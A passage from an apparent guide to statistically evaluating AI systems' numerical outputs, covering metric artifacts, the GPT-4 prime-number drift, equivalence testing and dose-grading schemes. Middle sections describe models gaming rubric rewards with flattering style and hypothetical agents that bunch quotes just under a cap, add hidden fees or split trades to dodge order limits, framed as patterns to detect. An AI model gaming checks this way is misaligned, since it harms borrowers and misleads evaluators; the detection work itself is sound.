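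The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. The researchers found the same pattern after partly resetting a small Qwen model 80 times and retraining it on news text with some multiple-choice questions. Some runs never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. An average also misleads in a case like this, because it describes a model of middling ability that few of the runs produced.

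A continuous metric doesn't guarantee predictable results either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's raw probabilities become a multiple-choice score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they expressed that probability as a share of the probability given to all the listed options, the correlation was still that strong for only about 40% of questions. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. Much of the unpredictability therefore came from the probabilities of the wrong answers, before anyone applied a cutoff.

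The dispute has narrowed but continues. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the range of words a model uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. When a pass rate jumps after an update, the easiest check for an evaluator is still the one from 2023, which is to score the same outputs again on a finer scale.

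### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A sudden fall can be misleading too. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the model's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between versions. Scientific American reported the result in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

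All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores 0%, though neither can tell whether a number is prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers as well. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The model's default answer had changed, but neither version was good at identifying primes.

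Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to chance. The March version classified most numbers of both kinds correctly, which seems to contradict the critics.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the two sets of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. The March version could classify 16,450 from its final zero, but it seems to have had no reliable method for composites without small factors.

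The March and June versions did respond differently to the prompt, which told the model to think step by step. The average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from June's one-word answers. This was a real problem for developers who relied on the old prompt, but the result is little evidence of what the June version could have done with a different prompt.

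Another of their tests asked for an amount, the number of "happy numbers" in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1). The share of exactly correct counts fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. That drop alone doesn't show whether the new answers were slightly or wildly off. The individual answers show that the June version nearly always replied 0 or 1, again a new default.

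The same mistake is easy to make when grading loan decisions. If every test application deserves approval, an update that makes the AI approve everyone will look like an improvement in judgment.

### Teaching and training to the cutoff

In these examples the cutoff distorted only the measurement, but it can also change behaviour when someone gains from a pass. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's figure rose when a pupil moved from just below the proficient score to just above it, but not when a pupil far below or far above the line made the same gain. Ho's *Beyond the Bubble* describes growing evidence that this incentive led to targeted teaching and outsized gains for pupils close to the line. The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) found that in Chicago, after the law and a similar local reform each took effect, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range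 but not for the lowest-scoring pupils.

Targeted teaching also makes the pass rate unreliable evidence about the students who weren't targeted. Converting a change in the pass rate into a shift in the average assumes that the whole distribution moved together, which targeted teaching prevents.

Pass/fail rewards create a similar incentive in language model training. Developers often train a model on a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model applies to each answer. Some methods mark each criterion yes or no and reward the fraction satisfied. Cole trained his model with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers pass a criterion, or all fail it, that criterion doesn't help separate them. Training therefore pushes the model to improve on criteria it meets only some of the time, and an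 answer that barely passes gets the same reward as an excellent one. This follows from the arithmetic of the rewards and doesn't show that models neglect the remaining cases as some schools did.

Cole cites earlier studies, some of them controlled demonstrations, in which rubric rewards of this kind rose while the behaviour the designers wanted stagnated or got worse. The exactly invisible changes that Cole describes are so far only constructions, not observed cases.

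Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in place of pass or fail, but models can game those too. Partial credit adds a second cutoff and an incentive to get just over it. On a rubric with seven criteria, an answer that touches on all seven earns 3.5 points, while one that fully meets three and ignores four earns 3. A continuous score has no cutoff, but a model could still raise its score with a flattering style that lifts every rating. He therefore advises checking gains against something other than the original judge, such as an answer key, an independent judge or a reading of the responses.

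### Looking for outputs bunched inside a limit

If a system adjusts its outputs to pass, some may cluster just inside the limit. Suppose the original loan agent has quoted 100,000 rates, and an update then makes it lower any quote between 12.0% and 12.4% to just under the 12% cap.

| Quoted rate | Quotes before | Quotes after |
|---|---|---|
| 11.6% to 11.8% | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| 11.8% to 12.0% | 601 | 1,087 |
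| 12.0% to 12.2% | 323 | 0 |
| 12.2% to 12.4% | 163 | 0 |

The pass rate improves from 99.4% to 99.9%, and the average rate falls by less than 0.001 percentage points. Only the counts on either side of the cap show what happened. An evaluator can look for this pattern as follows:

1. Sort the amounts into narrow bins, with one boundary exactly at the limit so that no bin mixes passes and failures.
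2. Estimate how many outputs the bins next to the limit should contain. An earlier version's outputs on the same cases are the best guide. Without them, draw a smooth curve through the bins farther away, leaving out those that the limit may have affected.
3. Compare the actual counts with the expected ones. If outputs moved from outside to inside, the surplus on one side should roughly match the shortage on the other.
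4. Repeat the comparison at values where there is no limit, such as 11.0% and 11.5%.

Chance typically shifts a count by about its square root, so when 601 quotes are expected, the actual count could easily be 575 or 625 but not 1,087. In a log of 1,000 quotes, the same comparison would be 11 against an expected 6, which is weak evidence. The check needs a lot of outputs because it uses only those near the limit.

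Many bunches have innocent causes. People and models tend to choose round numbers, and 12.0% is one, which is why the comparison at 11.0% is useful. Doses come in fixed steps, so they cluster at every tablet size. The lender may have set the cap at a rate that was already common. Or the software around the agent may reject any quote above the cap and request another, in which case the log contains only the quotes that passed.

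The agent may also be following instructions. If the lender told it never to quote above 12%, lowering a quote of 12.3% to 12% is what the lender wanted. Rerunning the same test cases with the stated limit changed to 11.5% helps separate these causes. If the quotes still cluster at 12%, the cause is probably rounding, but if the cluster moves to 11.5%, the agent is responding to the limit.

Even then, the evaluator has to find out whether the response did any harm by checking what the limit doesn't cover. An agent that lowers the rate to 11.99% might add a fee that costs the borrower more than the lower rate saves. A trading agent with a cap on each order can split one large trade into several orders just under the cap, so it is better to check the total position than the individual orders.

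A smooth distribution doesn't rule out that the limit is influencing an agent's decisions, because an agent that stays below the limit by varying amounts produces no visible cluster. Running the same cases with and without the limit can still reveal its effect, if the evaluator has kept the amounts.

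## Choosing what to score and how large a change matters

An evaluator can summarise a system's logged amounts by their average, the share beyond a limit, or the largest one. One update can improve one of these measures while making another worse, so she should choose a measure before she sees the results, based on how the amounts affect people.

### A procedure for choosing the outcome

1. Name who suffers when the amount is wrong, and work out how the harm grows as the amount changes.
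2. Decide whether the harm grows smoothly, jumps at a limit, or does both.
3. Pick the scale on which equal changes do roughly equal harm, whether that is a difference, a ratio or a logarithm.
4. Keep the sign of each error, so that too much and too little stay separate.
5. Decide whether the average, the tail or the single worst output matters most.
6. Set the margin, which is the largest change that is too small to matter, before running the test.

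The answers differ for a loan rate, a legal cap on loan rates, and a drug with a narrow safe range such as tacrolimus.

| | Loan rate | Legal cap | Tacrolimus dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The borrower | The lender | The patient |
| Shape of the harm | Smooth | Stepped | Mixed, in both directions |
| Scale | Percentage points | Above the cap or not | Logarithm of the dose |
| Main outcome | Average rate | Share above the cap | Shares too low and too high, and the size of the errors |

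On a $200,000 loan, each extra 0.1 percentage points costs the borrower about $200 in the first year, wherever the rate started. When harm is proportional to the amount like this, the average is enough to calculate the total. If 1,000 borrowers take such loans and the average rate rises by 0.4 points, together they pay about $800,000 more, however the increase is spread among them. (Who pays it is a separate question, which needs a comparison between groups.)

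Suppose a law stops the lender from collecting any interest on a loan with a rate above 12%. The lender then loses all its interest at 12.01%, just as it would at 20%, but loses none at 11.99%. The share of quotes above the cap is therefore what it needs to know. Borrowers below the cap still pay more when rates rise, so an evaluator responsible to both parties needs the average rate as well. If 12% is only the lender's internal limit, crossing it has no special consequence for anyone, and the average is the better main outcome.

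Too low a dose of tacrolimus risks rejection of a transplanted kidney, and too high a dose can damage it. Small differences in blood level matter little within the target range, but the danger grows the further the level is outside it. Crossing the edge of the range also matters, because a level outside it usually leads to a new dose and another blood test.

When harm grows faster than the dosing error, the average harm depends on how much the errors vary as well as on their average. If harm is proportional to the square of the error, for example, the average harm is proportional to the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. A version that gives every patient 0.2 mg too much scores 0.04 on this measure. A version whose doses are right on average, but whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 mg, scores 0.25, so it does about six times as much harm.

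### Scale and sign

Percentage changes treat rises and falls differently. FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the example of one patient whose score goes from 5 to 10 and another whose score goes from 10 to 5. The average change in score is zero. But the first change is +100% and the second is −50%, so the average percentage change is +25%, which looks like an overall improvement.

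Logarithms avoid this, because doubling an amount adds 0.69 and halving it subtracts 0.69. The FDA suggests them when a treatment is likely to multiply a score rather than add to it. They also suit drug doses, because doubling a dose roughly doubles the blood level whether the patient started on 2 mg or 4 mg. They don't suit the loan, where an extra percentage point costs the same number of dollars at 5% as at 10%. Percentage changes from zero and logarithms of zero are both undefined, which matters for a trading agent that can choose not to trade.

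If a dosing tool gives one patient twice the right dose and another half of it, the logarithmic errors average zero, as they would for a perfect tool. Dropping the signs gives an average error of 0.69, which shows that the doses are wrong but not whether they are too high or too low. The evaluator therefore needs the signed errors and some measure of their size.

A single rating of overall quality can hide the same kind of trade-off. ICH E9 (1998), the statistical guidance for drug trials that the FDA shares with other regulators, advises against using a drug's overall "usefulness" as the main outcome. A drug that has little effect on the disease but fewer side effects could get the same rating as a more effective one. Similarly, a dosing tool's "clinical acceptability" rating could stay the same while underdoses replace overdoses.

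### The average, the tail or the worst case

For leverage in trading, the average can be nearly useless. An agent that trades at 5 times its stake loses the whole stake if the price moves 20% against it. Suppose an update makes it trade at 3 times its stake in nine positions out of ten and at 23 times in the tenth. Its average leverage is still 5, but a 5% move against it is now enough to wipe out the stake in one position in ten.

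The FDA similarly notes that a questionnaire may measure pain well, yet its weekly average is a poor outcome if patients care most about their worst pain. The guidance cites interviews in which researchers asked people with chronic pain to rank several summaries of the same ratings, including the weekly average, the worst moment and the time spent with little or no pain. Evaluators of AI systems could ask borrowers or clinicians to rank possible summaries in the same way.

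The worst output tends to get more extreme as the number of cases grows, which makes it hard to compare between tests of different sizes. For the original loan agent, the highest of 100 quotes is typically about 12.0%, and the highest of 10,000 is about 13.1%. An evaluator who tests the new version on more cases than the old one will probably find a higher maximum even if nothing changed. A high percentile avoids this problem because a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. For this agent, the rate that 95% of quotes stay below is about 11.3%.

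If a single output could do irreparable harm, though, the evaluator should examine the extreme cases themselves, because she can't learn from a percentile what went wrong in an order that emptied an account.

### When a verdict should be the main outcome

Some decisions are binary, such as whether an agent grants a loan or a filter blocks a message. The person affected experiences only the action, so the verdict is the natural outcome to score, and scoring it loses no numerical information. A verdict is also appropriate when crossing a limit has real consequences, as with the legal cap.

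Even then, the verdict may not be the best evidence about how the system is changing. A commenter on Erik van Zwet's post has heard many doctors argue that they need yes-or-no data because they must eventually make a yes-or-no decision. The commenter replies that a track coach doesn't relabel her stopwatch "fast" and "slow" just because each runner will either make the Olympic team or miss it. An evaluator of a loan filter can count denials as the main outcome and also track the filter's risk estimates to see whether denials are likely to increase.

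Outcomes that look naturally binary can also hide a measurement. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, accepts "cured" and "not cured" as perhaps the only sensible categories in some trials of anti-infective drugs. He is less sure about counting who is alive at the end of a lung cancer trial. Researchers who choose the wrong length of follow-up can miss a real difference between treatments that the times of death would have shown.

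Another commenter on Van Zwet's post gives a counterexample from memory, a trial of the flu drug Tamiflu which concluded that it shortened symptoms by about 12 hours on average. According to the commenter, the drug often prevented illness in people who took it at the first sniffle and did little for anyone who took it later. If so, hardly any patient had the average benefit, and counting who fell ill would have been more informative. Van Zwet suspects there is a better measure than sick or not sick, but agrees that binary outcomes sometimes make sense.

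The third good reason for using a verdict is that measurements of the amount are unreliable and the category is more trustworthy. For example, a trading log might record correctly whether the exchange rejected each order but mix up dollars and numbers of shares in the order-size field. Until someone repairs the field, the count of rejected orders is the better outcome to score. Noise alone isn't a good reason to use a verdict, because a cutoff doesn't remove noise and turns small errors near the limit into wrong verdicts.

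### The dispute over responder analysis

Medical researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether to count "responders", the patients who pass a threshold of improvement. Few patients or doctors know what an average gain of two points on a memory scale means. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), guidance from the European drug regulator of the time, says that small but statistically significant average improvements are hard to interpret in diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy. Counting responders is meant to address this by expressing the benefit to individual patients.

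Slides from C-Path (2013), an American non-profit that works on drug development methods, make a similar point about questionnaires that patients fill in. A p-value below 0.05 doesn't show that a difference matters, and many of the scales are unfamiliar to people who read drug labels. An FDA advisory committee suggested judging nerve pain drugs by the percentage of patients who respond instead of the average change in pain, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Neuropathic Pain Trials*.

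Each of Senn's four objections has a counterpart in AI evaluation. The first is that even a well-placed threshold increases the required sample size, he estimates by 40% or more.

A second problem arises when a trial admits patients because of one high blood pressure reading. Part of that reading was probably chance, so the next one tends to be lower even without treatment, and some patients count as responders even if the treatment did nothing for them. This raises the response rate in both groups and can change the gap between them. The same effect appears when an evaluator builds a test set from cases that the old version has just failed. Some of those failures were chance, so even the old version would do better on a second run.

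Third, responder analysis usually classifies patients by how much they changed from their starting value. Senn says this change is already a less efficient measure than the final value statistically adjusted for the starting value, and that applying a threshold to it loses even more information.

His last objection is about cause, and more data wouldn't resolve it. Suppose a drug lowers every patient's blood pressure by exactly 5 units, the threshold for a response is also 5, and the measurements contain random error. About half the patients will be counted as responders. A reader may conclude that the drug worked for only half of them, although it worked equally well for all.

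The loan agent's pass rate can be misread in the same way. After the update, an extra 17 quotes in every 1,000 fail. Doctors often turn such a difference into a "number needed to treat" by dividing 1 by it, which here gives about 60. Every borrower pays 0.4 points more, but this figure could easily be read as one borrower harmed in every 60. Senn blames the popularity of this statistic for some of the demand for splitting outcomes into two categories.

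Defenders also point out that doctors often base diagnoses and treatments on cutoffs. But a cutoff can hide how strong the evidence is, as a commenter on Van Zwet's post shows. Doctors treat a blood level of the enzyme lipase above 300 units as a sign of acute pancreatitis, and such a result is usually said to be about nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. That figure combines all results above 300, though a result of 301 is almost no evidence of pancreatitis and one of 3,000 is strong evidence.

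Simplicity is a better reason to use categories when people must do the arithmetic themselves. In *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026) study infection risk in 870 heart patients, 16 of whom developed an infection. They score four yes-or-no factors, such as a stay of more than five days, and give each patient one point for each factor present. Staff can add up the points at the bedside, and 16 infections are too few to estimate a reliable weight for each factor. The study's cutoffs apply to predictors, however, and simple sums are unnecessary when a computer grades 10,000 loan quotes.

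The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Senn complains that the European guidance treats responder analysis as desirable. But EMEA acknowledges that the analysis loses information and says that, when the responder count isn't the main outcome, researchers should test for an effect on the original measurement. The responder count then helps readers judge whether the effect is large enough to matter. It doesn't have to be statistically significant, and it can't make up for a disappointing result on the main measurement.

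That answers most of Senn's complaint about efficiency but not his complaint about cause, because the guidance still presents the count as a benefit to individual patients. Snapinn and Jiang add that responder analysis fails at its main goal of showing that an effect is clinically relevant, because someone still has to decide whether five more responders per 100 patients is a worthwhile gain.

For AI evaluation, it is sensible to test the amounts and report the proportion beside them. This needn't require the extra cases that a verdict-only test does, because the proportion can be estimated from the continuous data. *DistdichoR a R Package for the distributional dichotomisation of continuous outcomes* (Sauzet, 2018) provides one method.

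### What regulators advise

Drug regulators permit categorized outcomes, with conditions. The FDA's text of ICH E9 says that categories may sometimes be desirable, such as whether diastolic blood pressure fell below 90 mmHg, and that they are most useful when they have clear clinical relevance. Under the guideline, researchers should define the categories in the protocol, because knowing the results could bias the choice, and should enlarge the sample to make up for the statistical power that categorizing loses.

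The FDA's 2023 draft expresses a stronger preference for the full measurement. It accepts a dichotomized outcome when the aim is to learn how often patients reach a clearly defined and important state, such as having no symptoms left. The sponsor of the trial should then:

- name a single threshold in advance;
- give evidence that patients or their carers see a meaningful difference between the states on either side of it;
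- derive the threshold from different data than the trial uses to show that the drug works;
- analyse the effect over a range of other thresholds as well.

If the only motive is to make the result easier to understand, the FDA says this is usually possible without dichotomizing the main outcome.

This document is still a draft. Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026), in *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*, list final versions of the other three documents in the series but only the April 2023 draft of this one. The European agency EMEA is now called the EMA. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity in drug approval* (2017) mentions new draft guidelines from the FDA and the EMA on testing several hypotheses at once, and the EMA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* still lists "responder" as a keyword.

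None of these documents covers AI evaluation, but the FDA's conditions are easy to apply to it. An evaluator who wants to use "within policy" as her main outcome could explain what changes for the borrower or the lender at 12%, choose the cap without looking at the new version's quotes, and also report the shares of quotes above 11% and 11.5%.

### Setting the margin

A *margin* is the largest change in an amount that the evaluator decides, before testing, is too small to matter. Suppose she sets the loan agent's margin at 0.2 percentage points in either direction. That is about $400 in the first year on a $200,000 loan, and someone should be able to explain why a smaller change is acceptable.

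The FDA describes how to find the smallest difference that patients would consider meaningful. Researchers compare patients' scores with an "anchor", another measure whose meaning is already clear. For instance, they ask patients whether they feel much better, a little better, the same or worse, and see which changes in the score go with "much better". Patients disagree, and different anchors give different answers, so the FDA expects a range instead of one number. A lender's anchors could be the rate difference that makes borrowers choose a competitor and the smallest price change that its managers would review.

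Some researchers set the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation. The FDA considers this insufficient by itself because it leaves out the patients' view. It also makes the margin depend on the test set. In the loan example, a margin of 0.2 points is a quarter of the quotes' standard deviation. If a more varied set of applicants doubled the spread, the same rule would allow a rise of 0.4 points, and borrowers would pay $800 more although only the test set had changed. The noise floor can't serve as the margin either, because it affects how many cases the evaluator needs, not how much extra interest a borrower can bear.

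The margin needn't be the same in both directions or at every starting value. An evaluator who puts borrowers first might allow an interest rate to fall by 0.3 points but rise by only 0.1. A half-milligram change in dose matters more to a patient on 1 mg than to one on 8 mg, which is another reason to express the dose margin as a ratio.

### Testing for equivalence

A small enough test will miss almost any change, so failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that an update changed nothing, though it is commonly used to claim that. With 20 quotes from each version, an ordinary test would miss the loan agent's real 0.4-point rise about two times in three. Treating "no significant difference" as "no drift" therefore gives people an incentive to run small tests.

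Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule that out. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Declare the margin, here 0.2 points.
2. Use a one-sided test at the 5% level to check whether the data rule out a rise of 0.2 points or more.
3. Do the same for a fall of 0.2 points or more.
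4. Conclude that the change is within the margin only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −0.2 and +0.2. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own limit. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because both have to succeed. EMEA gives the same reason for not correcting in trials that must show an effect on every one of several outcomes, since nobody can pick the most favourable result.

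| Quotes per version | Observed change in the average | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.10 | −0.32 to +0.52 | Inconclusive |
| 275 | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | Within the margin |
| 275 | +0.40 | +0.29 to +0.51 | Larger than the margin |
| 2,000 | +0.08 | +0.04 to +0.12 | A real change, but within the margin |

An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" for both of the first two rows, although the first is consistent with a rise of half a percentage point. The last row would count as significant, although the evaluator has already decided that a change of that size doesn't matter.

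If the update truly changes nothing, the number of quotes needed from each version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2σ² ÷ margin²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing at each end, or 20% in total, because an estimate can be too high or too low. With a standard deviation σ of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2, the result is about 275 quotes per version. Halving the margin would quadruple that number to about 1,100.

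Sending the same applications to both versions sharply reduces the number needed. If the two versions' quotes have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 28 pairs, or about 30 after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, it gives 55.

These numbers assume no change, which is optimistic for a real update. If the true average rises by 0.1 points, half the margin, a test with 275 quotes per version has only about a 43% chance of showing equivalence, and the evaluator would need about 790 per version for an 80% chance. A failed equivalence test may therefore mean only that the sample was too small to show that a nonzero change was acceptable, so it doesn't prove harmful drift.

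The best-known use of this method is the approval of generic drugs. Volunteers take the generic and the original, and researchers measure the peak level of the drug in the blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, regulators generally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages to lie between 80% and 125%. On a logarithmic scale, these limits are equally far from a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference, because 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25.

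This rule requires the whole interval to fit inside the limits, so a product whose true ratio was 80% would pass at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as letting a generic deliver 20% less of the drug. For drugs with a narrow safe range, European regulators tighten the limits to about 90% and 111%.

A margin that suits one kind of harm can be far too wide for another. Under the 80–125% rule, a lender could raise its average rate from 10.0% to 11.5% and still call the two versions equivalent if it tested enough quotes. Each borrower would pay about $3,000 more in the first year.

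### Equivalence claims for compressed language models

Developers of compressed language models often claim equivalence, saying that the compressed models perform almost as well as the originals. Singh examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None included a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with published answers to individual questions on the tasks it relied on. Five came with too little information for a reader to assess them at all. Singh argues only that the published evidence can't establish the claims, not that any of them are false.

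Singh proposes that developers declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report how many answers changed between right and wrong, compare their sample size with the number required, and release the individual answers. As with Kübler and colleagues' paired tests, the number of questions needed depends on how often the verdicts flip, not on how hard the questions are. Singh calculates that, at typical flip rates on MMLU, showing equivalence within 1 percentage point takes 8,656 questions, within 2 points takes 2,164, and within 3 points takes 962.

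One of Singh's experiments compared two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over five runs, their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but their verdicts differed on 17.7% of the problems. He calculated that it would take 2,730 problems to support a claim that the methods were equivalent within 2 points. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the random sample of text used for calibration reversed which method scored higher.

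His figures are too low, however. The formula uses 0.84, which allows for a miss at only one end, where the loan calculation uses 1.282. If two models are equal, the recommended sample has about a 60% chance of showing it, not the intended 80%. The correct figures are about 39% higher, or roughly 3,000 questions for MMLU and 3,800 for the comparison of the two methods. This strengthens his point that published tests are too small.

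Singh leaves the choice of margin to developers and uses 2 points throughout his audit for planning, without deriving that figure from any harm. Each answer is graded right or wrong, and the margin applies to the share that are right. That makes sense for exam questions but would be a poor choice for the loan agent. The agent's pass rate fell by 1.7 points, so with about 15,000 quotes per version it would have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, even though its average quoted rate rose by 0.4 points, twice what the evaluator was willing to accept.

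## Recording and grading numerical outputs

Testing a change in interest rates against a margin requires a record of the rates, so the log should include the amount for each case and enough context to interpret it later.

### The record for each case

| Field | Loan quote | Tacrolimus dose |
|---|---|---|
| Case, version and run | Application 412, new version, run 1 | Case 57, second prompt, run 1 |
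| Raw amount | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Unit | Percent per year | Milligrams per day, both doses together |
| Reference | 11.9, the old version's quote | 3.6 to 3.9, the protocol's range |
| Signed error | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Verdict and rule | Fail, above 12% | Pass, within 0.1 mg of the range |
| Status | Number given | Number given |

Patients take tacrolimus twice a day, so "2 mg" per dose and "4 mg" per day describe the same treatment. Unless the log records which unit was used, a reader can't distinguish a doubled dose from a change of wording. Most loans have no correct interest rate, so the reference is the rate the old version quoted on the same application, and the signed error is strictly a change from that rate. When the reference is a range, the signed error is zero for outputs inside the range and the signed distance to the nearer end for outputs outside it.

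The status field records whether the result was a number, a refusal, a reply with no number in it or a software failure. An empty cell must never become a zero. The full reply is also worth keeping, because the program that extracts the number may drop a decimal point or pick the wrong figure.

### A worked scheme for doses

Bizer and colleagues graded their tacrolimus tool on 288 simulated cases, using a scheme that others could copy. They checked the direction of the dose change, the calculation and the final dose, with a tolerance of 0.1 mg. They classed dangerous "sentinel" errors separately, including a change in the wrong direction, a doubled or halved dose, and a failure to pause the drug when the blood level was far too high.

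When an answer had several faults, the main analysis used only the most serious one, so that a bad decision didn't count more than once. The reviewers also listed every fault.

After a revision of the prompt, adherence to the protocol rose from 72.9% to 91.7% and dangerous ("sentinel") errors fell from 40 cases to 3, but rounding errors rose from 7 to 32. Counting sentinel errors separately was important because a single error count would have combined a large gain in safety with a much less serious rise in rounding errors.

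Measuring the size of each error would not have identified all the dangerous ones either. In two of the three remaining sentinel cases, the protocol was to skip one dose and retest the blood, but the tool cut the daily dose instead. An instruction to skip a dose doesn't specify a new daily dose, so there is no protocol figure to subtract from the tool's.

In the ten cases with a range of 3.6 to 3.9 mg, the nearest available doses are 3.5 and 4.0 mg, each exactly 0.1 mg outside. Either one passes under the 0.1 mg tolerance, even though the reviewers also logged a rounding error. This probably helps explain why 32 answers had rounding errors but only 24 failed. A dose of 5 mg fails against an upper limit of 4.8 mg because it is 0.2 mg over. Most programming languages calculate 4.0 − 3.9 as very slightly more than 0.1, so a direct comparison would fail a 4.0 mg dose that should pass. Storing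 doses as whole numbers of hundredths of a milligram avoids this.

Nearly all of the other 22 rounding errors were upward. Bizer and colleagues consider the rounding errors clinically irrelevant, and each one is small, but drift would first appear as small errors mostly in the same direction. The published results give the number of errors but not their average size in milligrams, which a column of signed errors would supply.

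### Amounts that exist only after some verdicts

A loan application has a *two-part outcome*: a verdict (approve or deny) and, only for approved applicants, an amount (the interest rate). Comparing average rates between model versions is therefore risky, because an update can change which applicants are approved and so whose rates are averaged.

| Applicants | Rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
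| 60 safer | 9% | Approved | Approved |
| 20 middling | 11% | Approved | Approved |
| 20 riskier | 12% | Denied | Approved |
| **Average among approved** | | **9.5%** | **10.0%** |

The average rises by half a point although no applicant's rate changed. An average can just as easily hide a real increase. If an update raises every rate by 0.5 points and stops approving the middling group of 20 people, the 60 remaining borrowers pay 9.5% on average, the same as the average before the update.

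The cleanest remedy is to ask for the amount in every case, as Bowen and colleagues did when they had models quote a rate even to applicants they would deny. Over all 100 applicants in the table, the average quote is 10.0% under both versions. However, nobody pays the rate quoted to a denied applicant, and asking for it may affect the verdict. Some deployed systems can't quote a rate for applicants they deny.

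Alternatively, the evaluator can compare only the cases that both versions approve. This correctly shows no change for 80 applicants in the first update and a rise of 0.5 points for 60 in the second. The evaluator can identify these cases by running both versions on the same applications, whereas a drug trial can't form the equivalent group directly because each patient usually gets only one of the treatments. Comparing only these cases leaves out everyone who gained or lost a loan, and they may be the people the update affected most. It also tends to leave out borderline applicants, particularly if approvals vary from run to run.

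If neither remedy is possible, the evaluator should report the approval rate, the average interest rate among approved applicants, and how many applicants moved each way between approval and denial. She shouldn't combine the two rates by entering denials as 0%, which would treat a refusal as an interest-free loan and show the average jumping from 7.6% to 10.0%. Zero is correct for some amounts, though. A trading agent that declines to trade has a position of zero, and its average exposure should include that zero.

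### How many grades to keep

Sometimes an exact record is impossible because a privacy rule allows only bands of interest rates, or because an older system logged nothing else. If the bands are well placed, recording them instead of exact rates loses less information than one might expect.

For a small shift in the average of a normal distribution, the relative efficiency of any set of grades is:

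relative efficiency = sum over grades of [φ(lower cutoff) − φ(upper cutoff)]² ÷ (share of outputs in the grade)

As before, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and it is zero at the open ends. With two grades, the formula reduces to the one for a verdict. The statistician David Cox published the best placements of the boundaries between grades in 1957.

| Grades | Best cutoffs, in standard deviations from the average | Information retained |
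|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% |
| 4 | 0 and ±0.98 | 88% |
| 5 | ±0.38 and ±1.24 | 92% |
| 6 | 0, ±0.66 and ±1.45 | 94% |

Adding a third grade helps the most, and it can also make it possible to distinguish a higher average from a wider spread, as Cole showed. Going beyond five grades adds little. The cutoffs needn't be exact, since five grades of equal size retain 90% of the information.

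Where the cutoffs are placed matters more than how many there are. Grading against the 12% cap alone retains 5% of the information about the loan agent's average, and adding a cutoff at 11% raises that to 36%. Cutoffs at 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% together retain 88% of that information and about 70% of the information about a change in spread.

A similar rule holds for rank tests, which suit ordered grades because nobody has to decide how many points "high" is worth. If the shares of outputs in the grades are p₁, p₂ and so on, a rank test on the grades retains about 1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + …) of the information it would have with no ties. If one grade holds 70% of the outputs, the test therefore retains at most about 66%, however finely the rest are divided. Under the 12% cap, one grade holds 99.4% of the loan quotes, so the test retains about 2%.

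These figures hold only if the evaluator knows roughly where the outputs will fall. If the average later moves by two standard deviations, most quotes may end up in one grade, which would make the scale nearly useless for detecting the next change. Extra grades at both ends reduce this risk and take little effort to add.

### Testing against a stricter limit

Factory inspectors faced the same problem with gauges. A gauge is a template that a part either fits or doesn't, so it doesn't measure the part's size. In a good factory almost every part passes the gauge for the real tolerance, so an inspector learns little from a small sample. Narrow-limit gauging uses a stricter gauge that a fair number of good parts will fail. If more parts start to fail it, the inspector can tell that the process is drifting, often before any defective parts are made. W. L. Stevens worked out the statistics in 1948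 for a pair of gauges, one on each side of the target. Inspectors can track the average size using the difference between the numbers of parts failing on the two sides, and the spread using their sum.

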